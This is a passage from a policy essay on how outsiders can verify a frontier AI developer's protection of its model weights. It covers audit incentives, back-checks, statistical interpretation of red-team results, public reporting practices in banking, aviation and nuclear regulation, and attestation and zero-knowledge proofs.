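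A stricter seal, from the Better Business Bureau's online arm, may have done better. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample failed, compared with about 7 expected at the failure rate of uncertified sites, but chance could explain the gap. Among sites with downloads or forms, Edelman's estimate for this seal was negative, though that could also be due to chance. The programme had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants. Strict checking is slow, but a certifier of frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen customers, so it would have time to check each one strictly.

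### Ratings from outside the network

Several companies sell security ratings that they calculate without the rated organisation's help, using only signs that anyone on the internet can observe, so the ratings reveal no secrets. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested whether such signs predict security incidents. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network, covering such things as badly configured mail servers and the amount of spam coming from its addresses. They trained a model on these measurements and more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. At one setting, the model flagged 90 percent of the organisations that had an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of those that had none.

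That is impressive for a method that uses no internal data, but most of the flags would still be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 organisations (1 percent) have an incident, the model flags 90 of them and 990 of the other 9,900, so only one in twelve flagged organisations is a victim.

The incidents also differ from a theft of weights. Liu and colleagues left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders. In the largest of their three databases, 368 of the roughly 700 incidents they used were attacks on web applications and 16 were espionage. They believe organisations greatly under-report incidents.

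Outside measurements can also describe the wrong company. When someone defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues had to count the whole network of Linode, which hosted the site, as the victim. Similarly, a rating of a frontier developer could miss weights stored in a cloud partner's data centre. A poor rating is still worth asking about, since a company that neglects its mail servers may neglect other things, but a good rating is little evidence that the weights are safe from an insider or a state.

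*Cloudy With a Chance of Breach*, a set of slides for network operators by Karir, Liu and colleagues, lists setting insurance premiums among the possible uses of such forecasts. An insurer has a better reason to be accurate than TRUSTe had, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. A developer could even indicate its overall risk, without describing any of its controls, by publishing the price and payout of its policy. If Larkspur pays $2 million a year for a policy that pays $100 million after a theft of its weights, an insurer that expects a profit must think a claim is less than 2 percent likely in a given year.

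But the insurer pays only for thefts that someone discovers, and it can exclude attacks by states. It would also have few past cases on which to base a premium, since RAND counted only one or two leaks of a leading model. The premium might therefore reflect guesswork, or the insurer's reading of the same audit that customers are trying to judge.

Breach records also make it hard to tell whether certification works. A company that pays for a certificate may also pay for good engineers, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. But certified companies would look worse if they have good logs and so discover more of their own breaches, or if they sought certification because they had just had a breach. A better test would be to certify a random half of a group of companies and then search for intruders in both halves with the same tools, much as the engineering colleges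 measured both groups of plants in Gujarat.

### The accusations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certificates, of fabricating evidence of compliance and writing conclusions that audit firms approved without checking (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another compliance vendor, Captain Compliance, traces the accusation to a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports. According to the post, the analysis covered 494 SOC 2 reports, customers had paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it.

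Delve has disputed some of the claims, and the accusations remain unproven. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says such practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable.

A customer who receives one SOC 2 report can't easily tell whether anyone did the tests it describes. DeepDelver's accusation against Delve, whether or not it is true, depended on comparing hundreds of reports. Confidentiality agreements normally prevent that, and it was possible only because of a leak. The Gujarat evidence also depended on having many readings, because a single reading just under the limit would have been unremarkable, and the suspicious fact was that 73 percent of them fell there. If auditors of weight security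 send their full reports only to the developer that commissioned them, nobody will be able to make such a comparison.

### Choosing, paying and checking an auditor of weights

Audits of weight security could copy most of the Gujarat reform. An independent body would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each frontier developer, and pay them a fixed fee from a fund that all developers pay into. The audits would have to be compulsory, because otherwise the developers with the most to hide could opt out or choose a certificate that is easier to get.

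Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform support one another. If auditors get higher fees but nobody checks their work, they can pocket the extra money. Checks alone are weak if the client still chooses the auditor, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in business. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the audit. A developer that adopted only one of these measures and advertised its auditor as independent would deserve some scepticism.

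An auditor should probably stay with an AI developer for longer than the one year it might spend at a factory. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, and an auditor might need months to learn where a developer keeps its weights. Three years seems sensible. The auditor should also publish its fee and how many days its staff spent on site. These figures would not help a thief, but they would let readers spot a fee far below the cost of the work, which was one of the clearest warning signs in Gujarat.

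A second team could then repeat part of the audit. If it retested a random 52 of the 262 controls on RAND's list for SL3, it would have about a 90 percent chance of examining at least one of ten controls that the first auditor had falsely passed. The chance falls to about 49 percent with three false passes and 20 percent with one. Back-checks are therefore more likely to expose an auditor who skips much of the work than one who lies only about the most important control. The second team could improve its odds by always including the few controls whose failure would let a thief take the weights directly.

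Auditors would find it harder to avoid depending on one client in such a small industry. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. An auditor that worked only for six frontier developers, and charged them equally, would earn about 17 percent of its income from each. A ban on working at two developers at once, which developers have considered for outside evaluators, would raise that share to 100 percent. Paying auditors from a common fund would remove much of the pressure to please a developer, because the developer could not withhold the money.

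The auditors need supervision too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a non-profit body that decides who may do audits, investigates auditors and fines them. A similar body for weight security could compare full reports from different developers, commission the back-checks and bar careless auditors. Edelman, writing about website seals, suggests that certifiers could be liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, and that regulators could require them to publish complaints. Complaints about weight security would need editing before publication, since some would point to a weakness.

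Employees are often the only people who know that an audit is wrong. DeepDelver wrote anonymously, posted several backup copies of the accusation, and told reporters how to get in touch if the email account stopped working. An engineer at Larkspur who knew that the approval logs were false would face a harder choice, because a public post might show thieves how to get in. The engineer needs someone outside the company who can receive the full details in confidence, and legal protection against being fired for contacting them. The supervisory body is the natural choice, because a channel run by the auditor would be useless for complaints about the auditor.

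### Scarce experts, cost and secrecy

The main objection to random assignment is that few people can judge defences against a capable state, and many of them already work for developers or governments. If only three firms are qualified and two of them advise the company, assignment can hardly be random. In Gujarat, where the new system paid nearly twice the going rate, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. Higher fees would probably attract more security auditors too, but it takes years to train someone to judge whether SL4 defences would hold. For now, it may be more realistic to assign auditors randomly for SL3 and ask governments to lend specialists for the higher levels. Back-checkers could come from a different kind of organisation, as in Gujarat, where they came from engineering colleges.

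Cost is a weaker objection. Duflo and colleagues estimate that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water, though they call the figures far from definitive. A $2 million audit and back-check would cost less than 3 percent of the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4. The greater burden may fall on the developer's security engineers, who would have to spend time explaining their systems to two teams instead of fixing them. There is also tentative evidence that a few back-checks can improve other audits. Auditors in Gujarat who had recently had a back-check became more accurate even at plants outside the new system.

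The most serious objection is that each safeguard lets more people learn the defences. If Larkspur gets a new audit team of ten people every three years, thirty outsiders will have studied its protections after nine years. Keeping one team throughout might limit that number to ten, but the team would have nine years to grow friendly with the client. Back-checks expose much less, because four people could divide the 52 controls so that each sees about 13 and none needs the full report. If a developer can accept only one additional safeguard, it should choose back-checks over frequent rotation. It should also be able to object to a named auditor on security grounds, provided the supervisory body decides whether the objection is genuine.

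### From factories to frontier developers

Pollution has a true level that a second team can measure. Back-checks can similarly show that an auditor told the truth about individual security controls, such as whether an employee's request for access really needs a second approval. But the overall security level is a prediction about an attack that may never happen, so back-checks can't confirm an auditor's judgement that a crime syndicate would fail to steal the weights.

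An experiment on half a dozen AI developers would also reveal almost nothing, whereas Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. They think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that reporting has not been reliably honest even in very concentrated US markets. A false audit of weight security might also stay hidden for longer than a false pollution reading, so the auditor's reputation would suffer later, if at all.

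Edelman's result applies less directly to frontier developers, because their customers include banks and governments whose own security staff are less easily persuaded by a seal. The lesson about self-selection still applies when there are several standards and each developer chooses which one to meet.

The Gujarat reform worked because the auditors already knew how to measure pollution but had been paid not to. Similar rules would probably make auditors of weight security more honest about what they find, but wouldn't help auditors who have never seen how an intelligence service breaks into a company.

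## Red-team results: what a published test outcome shows

A company can learn whether its defences would stop a capable intruder by hiring a red team, a group of authorised testers who try to get past those defences as a real attacker would. In 2024 RAND listed outside red-teaming among its priorities for protecting weights. It thought frontier developers could adopt every measure on the list within a year, though none was in wide use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report the results of such tests, along with relevant breaches and repairs, because a breach should lower confidence in security that looked adequate on paper.

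An auditor can only predict whether a gang would fail to steal the weights, but a red team can try to steal them. Suppose that Larkspur hires a red team and then announces, "The red team did not obtain the weights." Readers couldn't tell from this whether the team was two trainees who gave up after a weekend or veterans of an intelligence agency who worked on it for a year.

### What the sentence leaves out

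Undercover inspectors regularly try to carry fake weapons through US airport checkpoints, and people have argued for years about how good these testers are. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, called them "super terrorists" who knew the screening rules exactly (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). After another round of tests in 2017, an anonymous source claimed that the inspectors had used secretaries and administrative workers (Security Sales & Integration, *TSA Fails Deplorably in Latest Undercover Airport Security Tests*).

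The meaning of a red-team result depends on how skilled the testers were and what they knew. Screeners who miss a fake bomb carried by a secretary have a bigger problem than screeners who miss one hidden by an expert. If experts with Larkspur's design documents can't reach the weights, that is good evidence for the defences. A failed attempt by beginners is weaker evidence, because they would probably have failed anyway.

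Time matters as much as skill. Four testers working for six weeks put in about six person-months, while the ten professionals in RAND's crime syndicate would put in 60 over half a year. Larkspur can make up some of the difference by giving its testers a head start, such as an ordinary employee's account. The Bank of England, which oversees tests on British banks, recommends scenarios that begin with a malicious insider or a compromised supplier, because defences may be thinner inside a network than at its edge (Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*). A test that testers fail despite starting with an employee's account is therefore much stronger evidence of good protection than one they fail starting with no access.

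No responsible company lets its testers bribe an engineer or threaten her family, so a clean result is no evidence that those methods would fail. Larkspur may also have to exclude its partners' data centres from the test, because it can't authorise a break-in at someone else's building.

Readers also need to know whether the defenders expected the test. *Aviation Security* (2019), a review by GAO, the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, has unusually good evidence on this. TSA had its own airport staff and a headquarters team run the same undercover scenarios, and GAO compared about 12,000 results from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. At passenger checkpoints, screeners caught the airport staff's fake threats more often than the headquarters team's in all three six-month periods. The gap was larger than TSA's limit for considering the data reliable.

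GAO's auditors found some likely reasons when they watched tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener told the auditors that staff often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

### No successes in five attempts, or in thirty

Suppose that Larkspur commissions several attempts, each with the same chance p of success and none affecting the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. By a common convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they can't rule out, the 95 percent upper bound, is

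p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95 percent upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 30 | 10 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

If all five attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent, because at that rate five failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The rate could also be close to zero, but five attempts are too few to show that. When 30 or more attempts all fail, dividing 3 by the number of attempts closely approximates this upper limit.

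The bound applies to one attack, and a developer may face many. Thirty clean tests can't rule out a success rate of just under 10 percent. If ten independent attacks each had that success rate, at least one would succeed about 63 percent of the time.

Real tests are weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the attempts are not independent. A team that has failed once knows what stopped it, and defenders who have caught it once are watching for it. TSA's headquarters inspectors test several checkpoints at the same moment and then leave the airport, because they can't stop word from spreading after the first round. If 30 attempts by the same team all fail at the same obstacle, they may provide little more evidence than one attempt, for which the upper bound is 95 percent. A thief who knows a way around that obstacle might succeed the first time.

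The tests are also not a fair sample of what thieves would do, because the developer chooses the testers, the date and the rules. A thief can look for the worst-protected copy and wait for a holiday weekend. Hiring a different firm for each test helps a little. In its *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), the Bank of England strongly encourages banks to do this and adds that regulators will question those that don't.

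A developer can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a team has a 50 percent chance of reaching Larkspur's weights. If Larkspur commissions five independent tests, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one team will fail, and Larkspur can publish only that result. Before testing starts, TSA's headquarters inspectors write down the rules for excluding a result, to guard against a similar temptation. They must also report a confidence interval with every detection rate. A developer could adopt both practices, and should publish the number of tests it has commissioned.

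Repairs make the results harder to interpret. Suppose that one of five attempts succeeds and Larkspur closes the route the team used. Larkspur should not then count all five attempts as failures, which would lower the upper bound from 66 percent to 45 percent. The team may have found only one of several routes, and nobody knows whether the repair works until someone tests it. The repair may also have opened a new gap elsewhere. Because the original result describes the system before the repair, Larkspur should report the success, the repair and the outcome of a retest separately.

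### Banks, power plants and airports

Regulators in other sectors have had to decide how much to publish about tests like these. CBEST, a British programme for testing banks, has run since 2014. An independent firm identifies the attackers a bank plausibly faces, and accredited testers then imitate them against the bank's live systems. Only a small group of senior people at the bank knows about the test, and they must tell the regulator immediately if anyone else finds out. The regulator normally receives the full, unredacted reports and supervises the repairs.

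The public gets a single summary of many tests. For 2025 the Bank of England reported 469 successful tactics across 13 assessments, or about 36 per assessment. It sorted the weaknesses into five broad areas, such as access control and staff training, and named no bank. It did not publish how many tactics failed or how many teams reached their final target, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Before 2023 only participating firms saw the results, according to Linklaters' *UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023).

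Pooling test results would protect AI developers less well than it protects banks, because there are so few AI developers. If a summary stated that four of six frontier developers had poor monitoring, a thief who picked one at random would have a two-in-three chance of picking one with poor monitoring. A safer summary would cover several years of tests or include the cloud companies that store weights for developers.

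The European programme, TIBER-EU, comes close to the opposite of a pooled summary. At the end of a test, the supervising authority gives the tested company a signed attestation. ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), issued by the European Central Bank, lists what it must contain:

- the start and end dates, and how many days the active attack lasted
- the critical functions in scope, and any of them that the testers did not test
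- outside suppliers and other financial companies that took part
- whether the company used its own staff as testers
- the documents that the authority examined, which in the standard form include the testers' report and the plan for repairs

The authority attests only that the test followed the rules, not to its outcome. A bank whose testers reached every target could receive the same attestation as one that stopped them, so a customer would be wrong to treat the attestation as a pass.

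Other authorities can still see from the form that a proper test took place, and can recognise that test (ECB's *TIBER-EU*). Significant banks in the EU must undergo such a test at least every three years (A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025). A developer that operates in several countries would benefit from the same arrangement, because each repeated test reveals its defences to another group of outsiders. The form also includes many of the details missing from Larkspur's announcement.

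The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes the outcomes of mock attacks on commercial nuclear plants. Every three years, at each plant, a mock attack force tries to reach and pretend to destroy enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. NRC inspectors first tour the site and study where the guards will stand, then design the attacks with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. A separate force stays on duty to protect the plant, so the guards being tested know that the attack is an exercise. The exercises therefore test how well the guards fight off an attack more than whether they would notice one coming.

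According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which also covers two sites that process highly enriched uranium, the exercises in 2025 ended as follows:

| Outcome | Exercises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 30 | The guards carried out the approved defence plan effectively |
| Marginal | 1 | The attackers "destroyed" some of a critical set of equipment, but not all of it |
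| Ineffective | 2 | The guards did not carry out the plan effectively |
| Indeterminate | 0 | Something went wrong with the exercise itself |
| Cancelled | 3 | Bad weather in two cases, a gap in government funding in the third |

These counts don't show how or where the attackers got through in the two ineffective exercises. Those details are in a separate enclosure that the public can't read. The NRC also includes the cancelled exercises, so readers can see that it didn't drop a bad result. If the 33 exercises were independent and representative, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of ineffective ones would be about 18 percent, three times the observed rate of 6 percent.

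From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year. The NRC gave all eight its mildest rating, Green, which means "very low" significance. Readers could not have learned from the ratings alone that the guards had ever performed badly, so it matters that the NRC also publishes the outcomes.

The evidence may soon become weaker, because after the 2026–2028 cycle the NRC plans to stop running the exercises and instead observe a single one that the plant conducts itself. In GAO's airport comparison, screeners did better when local staff ran the tests. But NRC inspectors will be present at the plant's exercise, which may prevent the most obvious lapses.

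The public summary of a security test can contain almost nothing. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), the internal watchdog over TSA, published one page about its 2015 airport tests, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015). The number of tests, the names of the airports and the results are secret, though the department, TSA and some congressional committees received them. The public learned that the inspector general had made one recommendation.

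The summary of DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), which covers the next round of tests, mentions vulnerabilities in screener performance, equipment and procedures, and says that the report makes eight recommendations. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) uses nearly the same wording, with three recommendations.

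A summary like this could describe a failure rate of 5 percent or 95 percent. The actual figures came from leaks. Officials told Fishel and colleagues that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests in 2015. When ABC News asked a source whether the rate in 2017 was 80 percent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." Publishing a failure rate before anyone has fixed the problem carries a real risk, because terrorists could have used the leaked 2015 figure to judge their chances, though not to learn which method had worked.

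Too much secrecy can also keep a flaw from being fixed. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that DHS had restricted a key finding from new checkpoint tests in 2025 to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after the inspector general issued the report, TSA had not sent the required response. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had told lawmakers under oath that the department had implemented all the recommendations, but the inspector general wrote that his office had received no evidence of this.

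Outsiders can monitor repairs without learning what was broken. GAO's 2019 public version of a classified review is an example. Since 2015, TSA's inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for fixing them, and by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none of them. In some cases TSA took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. Publishing these figures showed Congress that the process wasn't working and revealed very little that a terrorist could use.

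### Five measures a developer could publish

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers track figures such as how quickly they respond to incidents and how long testers need to get past a protection. Tracking these figures internally is harmless, but publishing them may help thieves and gives the developer a reason to make them look good.

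| Measure | What it tells an attacker | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Little if the developer passes; a fail marks an easier target | Hire weak testers, or define success narrowly |
| Attacker class resisted | Who would probably fail, and therefore who might not | Describe an ordinary team as a simulated state attacker |
| Time to detection | How long an intruder could expect to work unnoticed | Warn the staff, or leave out intrusions that nobody noticed |
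| Cost to succeed | Whether a theft would be worth the expense | Hire expensive testers, or count their paperwork |
| Share of findings fixed on time | Little if everything is fixed; otherwise, that known weaknesses remain | Set late deadlines, or mark findings as fixed without a retest |

A developer can pass a red-team test even if the testers nearly succeeded. If the testers gained control of the system that stores the weights on their last afternoon and ran out of time to copy anything, Larkspur could truthfully announce that they didn't obtain the weights. The team and Larkspur should therefore agree beforehand on a definition of success that includes being able to copy the weights. The testers then don't have to make a copy, which would itself need protecting.

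A claim to resist a class of attacker, such as RAND's crime syndicates, is the most useful of the five to customers and the hardest to establish by testing. Testers can imitate a syndicate's goals, but they rarely have as much time and are never as free to break the law. The gap is even wider for state attackers. The claim is more credible when an auditor makes it as a judgement, using the test as one piece of evidence.

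Time to detection matters because large files take time to steal. If Larkspur's limits on outgoing data mean that copying the weights takes at least 20 days, staff who notice an intruder after two days have time to stop the theft, but after 25 days it may be too late. An average detection time can be misleading because it may leave out intruders whom staff never noticed. If staff notice four red teams after two days each and never notice a fifth, Larkspur could still report an average of two days. Publishing the exact figure would also tell thieves how long they are likely to have before staff notice them. Larkspur could instead report how many teams its staff noticed before those teams could have finished copying the weights, which in this example is four out of five.

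The cost to succeed can be compared directly with the value of the weights, but it depends on the access the attacker starts with. If a team that starts with an employee's account reaches the weights after $300,000 of work, a dishonest employee who already has an account might do it for less, and an outsider would probably need more. Publishing the figure would also encourage a gang that thinks the weights are worth $10 million to try. If the team spends $300,000 and fails, Larkspur can say only that this was not enough for those testers. Developers should share the cost to succeed only with their auditors and perhaps their insurers.

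The share of findings fixed on time is the safest result to publish, provided the developer first fixes the serious ones. It also rewards testers for finding problems, unlike a pass mark, which gives the developer a reason to hire testers who miss them. But a percentage is easy to distort. Larkspur could fix 19 of 20 findings and report 95 percent even if the remaining one gives an attacker direct access to the weights. It should count serious findings separately, let the testers decide which are serious, and have them confirm the repairs. The Bank of England similarly tells banks to check that a repair works in practice and reduces their exposure.

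### A reporting template

A useful public report would combine the conditions listed in a TIBER-EU attestation with outcomes, as the NRC publishes them. Larkspur might complete it like this:

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Testers | Four people from an outside firm that had not worked for Larkspur before |
| Active testing | 3 May to 13 June 2027 |
| Starting access | An ordinary employee's account, and the design documents for the storage system |
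| Targets | Every copy of the Larkspur-3 weights on Larkspur's own sites; partners' data centres were out of scope |
| Methods not permitted | Bribery, threats, physical force, and anything that could interrupt the public service |
| Who knew | Five senior staff; nobody on the team that monitors the network |
| Definition of success | Being able to copy the complete weights |
| Result | The testers did not succeed |
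| Detection | Staff noticed the intrusion before the testers could have finished copying the weights |
| Serious findings | 12, of which Larkspur fixed 10 by the deadlines set before the test and 2 late; the testers confirmed all 12 repairs |
| Earlier tests | Two since January 2025; the testers succeeded in one of them |
| Confirmation | Our auditor has read the testers' full report and confirms that this summary is fair |

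Larkspur would probably most like to delete the row on earlier tests. Without it, readers would see one clean result and not know that an earlier team had succeeded. Including the row adds little security risk if Larkspur has closed the route that team used and had someone retest it. Larkspur should also wait for the fix and retest before publishing the rest of the report, but no more than six months, because the result goes out of date.

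The report gives the number of serious findings without describing them, so readers have to trust the testers and the auditor that the findings were real and the repairs work. For some software flaws, testers could instead prove cryptographically that the flaw exists without revealing it.

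## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of security claims

Audits and red-team tests depend on people, who can lie or make mistakes. For a few narrow claims, an outsider can instead check a chip's signature or a mathematical proof without learning how the defences work.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. It relies on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's administrators can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a process with roughly these steps:

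1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, the computer runs each layer of software through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Engineers call these fingerprints measurements.
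3. An outsider sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the measurements and a new public key that the enclave has just created. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected values. If everything matches, the outsider can encrypt a secret with the new public key, and only that enclave can read it.

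The outsider also has to know which program produces the expected fingerprint. A developer can show this with a reproducible build, which means publishing the source code so that anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, and therefore the same fingerprint. One honest person who rebuilds the program and gets a different fingerprint can expose a substitution. Without a reproducible build, an outsider learns that the server is running some fixed program but not what the program does.

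### One claim worked through

Larkspur wants to show its customers that only approved software can decrypt the Larkspur-3 weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic, describes a way to enforce this. Larkspur encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key service, so a thief who copies the disk can't read them. When an enclave starts, it sends the key service an attestation report. The service compares the measurements in the report with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key so that only that enclave can use it. If the software has been altered, the service doesn't send the key.

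So far, only Larkspur's own key service has checked the enclaves' reports. A customer could also request a report from an enclave, but it would show only that this enclave is running the approved software. It would not show that the key service refuses the key to everyone else, which Larkspur's claim also depends on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who took over an administrator's cloud account could rewrite the service's rules and obtain the key. Larkspur can avoid this by running the key service inside an enclave too, which would let customers check its rules by attestation. RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 already require the key to stay inside an enclave.

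The approved software can be public, because it is a general program for loading and running models and contains no secrets. This eases the transparency-security trade-off for one part of Larkspur's defences, since a thief who has read the program still needs the key. Customers must still trust several things, though:

- **The chip maker.** It could certify a fake chip or lose control of its signing keys. The chip's lowest layer of software is also closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it.
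- **The approved code.** A program with the right fingerprint can still have a bug that leaks the weights. Someone competent has to read the code.
- **Physical custody.** NVIDIA has published a design that lets customers run a closed model on their own machines while the developer keeps control of the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks from what the design protects against, along with side channels, which are clues such as timing that a computer gives off as it works. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a similar product from another AI developer, lists the same two risks.
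- **The completeness of the inventory.** An unlisted server with a copy of the weights never has to produce a report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave insecure backups outside the scope of their design, and an ordinary copy left over from training would defeat it too.

A bank that runs Larkspur-3 on its own premises would have physical custody of the machines, so Larkspur would rely on the bank to guard them. If a copy is in a cloud company's data centre, both Larkspur and its customers rely on the cloud company's guards.

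### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024 to protect its users' data. When a request to its AI features is too demanding for a phone, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements appear in a public log can read it. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without being detected. The phone does the same job as Larkspur's key service, but it protects a request instead of a key to the weights.

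Apple also tries to address custody of the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch, then checks the hardware again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's published source code and its rewards for researchers who find ways around the protections.

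However, researchers may get the software late. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update replaces it, so phones could trust a faulty version for weeks before anyone outside Apple can examine it. The delay would be worse for model weights, since a thief needs only a week to copy them and the developer can't recall the copy. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security firm, adds that the guarantees are limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so a user who distrusts Apple can't check a signature from anyone else.

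Apple's 2026 extension of the system to Google's data centres partly meets this objection. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for components an attacker could use to extract user data, attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers, so corrupting one is not enough. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and a server missing from the ledger can't receive requests. This addresses the inventory problem well for data that arrives after the ledger exists. It works less well for weights, because Larkspur may have copied them before it started a ledger.

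### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The simplest tool that needs no special chip is a commitment, which lets Larkspur fix a fact now and reveal it later. Before a red-team test, Larkspur could write down its definition of success, add a long random number, and publish the hash of the two together. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, and the random number prevents a thief from guessing short texts such as "pass" and "fail" and hashing each one to see which matches. Larkspur also can't find a different text that gives the same hash. After the test, it shows an auditor the text and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash to confirm that Larkspur didn't change the definition.

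A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because the secret is never revealed. The computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Suppose Ana can colour a map in three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, and she wants to convince Ben of this without showing him the colouring.

1. Ana swaps the three colours around at random, so that red might become blue everywhere, and gives Ben a separate commitment to each country's colour.
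2. Ben picks one border.
3. Ana opens the commitments for the countries on either side, and Ben checks that the two colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

Ben sees only two different colours chosen at random, so he learns nothing about the colouring. If Ana doesn't have a valid colouring, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 12 borders, Ben has at least a 1 in 12 chance of picking such a border in each round. The chance that Ana goes undetected for 100 rounds is at most (11/12)^100, or about 1 in 6,000.

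Mathematicians can translate any statement whose proof a computer can check quickly into a map of this kind, so the example applies to all such statements. Practical systems use faster methods. Larkspur could commit to its log of access to the weights and prove that every entry carries valid signatures from two different employees, without naming the employees. The proof would still be valid if an engineer had copied the weights without leaving an entry in the log.

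### Proving that a flaw exists

Publishing the details of a flaw in widely used software puts users at risk, but the vendor may ignore a private warning. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets someone who finds a flaw prove it exists without showing how to trigger it. Both sides start from the same public program. The tool translates the program for a simplified processor and produces a huge logic circuit that accepts an input only if that input makes the program do something forbidden, such as writing outside its allotted memory. The finder then proves in zero knowledge that they know such an input.

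Cuéllar and colleagues tested the tool on old versions of three real programs, using flaws that were already public:

| Program | Steps needed to trigger the flaw | Time to prove it | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, which converts images for a games console | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

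A modern processor runs 1.3 million steps in about a millisecond, so the proof took roughly a hundred million times as long as the attack. It ran on a machine with 128 processor cores and two terabytes of memory. The verifier also learned an upper limit on the number of steps and, for OpenSSL, which kinds of instruction the attack used. Because the prover and verifier exchange messages throughout, the proof convinces only the verifier who takes part. A red team that wanted to convince six developers would have to repeat the proof six times or find one verifier that all six trust.

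A red team might still find such a proof useful if it discovered a flaw in storage software that several frontier developers buy from the same vendor. The developers could insist that the vendor fix the flaw before anyone outside the team knew the details. But a thief who heard about the proof would learn that this version of the software was worth searching for flaws.

Larkspur would rather prove that its software has no flaws. This is much harder, because the proof has to cover every possible input, whereas one bad input is enough to show that a flaw exists. Cuéllar and colleagues cite separate work on analysing all runs of a program at once in zero knowledge. Such analysis is conservative, so it would also flag some safe programs. It also covers only the kinds of flaw that its designers thought to define.

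### Tests inside sealed computers

To test a closed model in an enclave, the developer loads the weights and the auditor loads the questions, and neither sees what the other loaded. Without an enclave, the auditor usually has to ask for a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target, or send the questions to the developer, which might then train the model on them.

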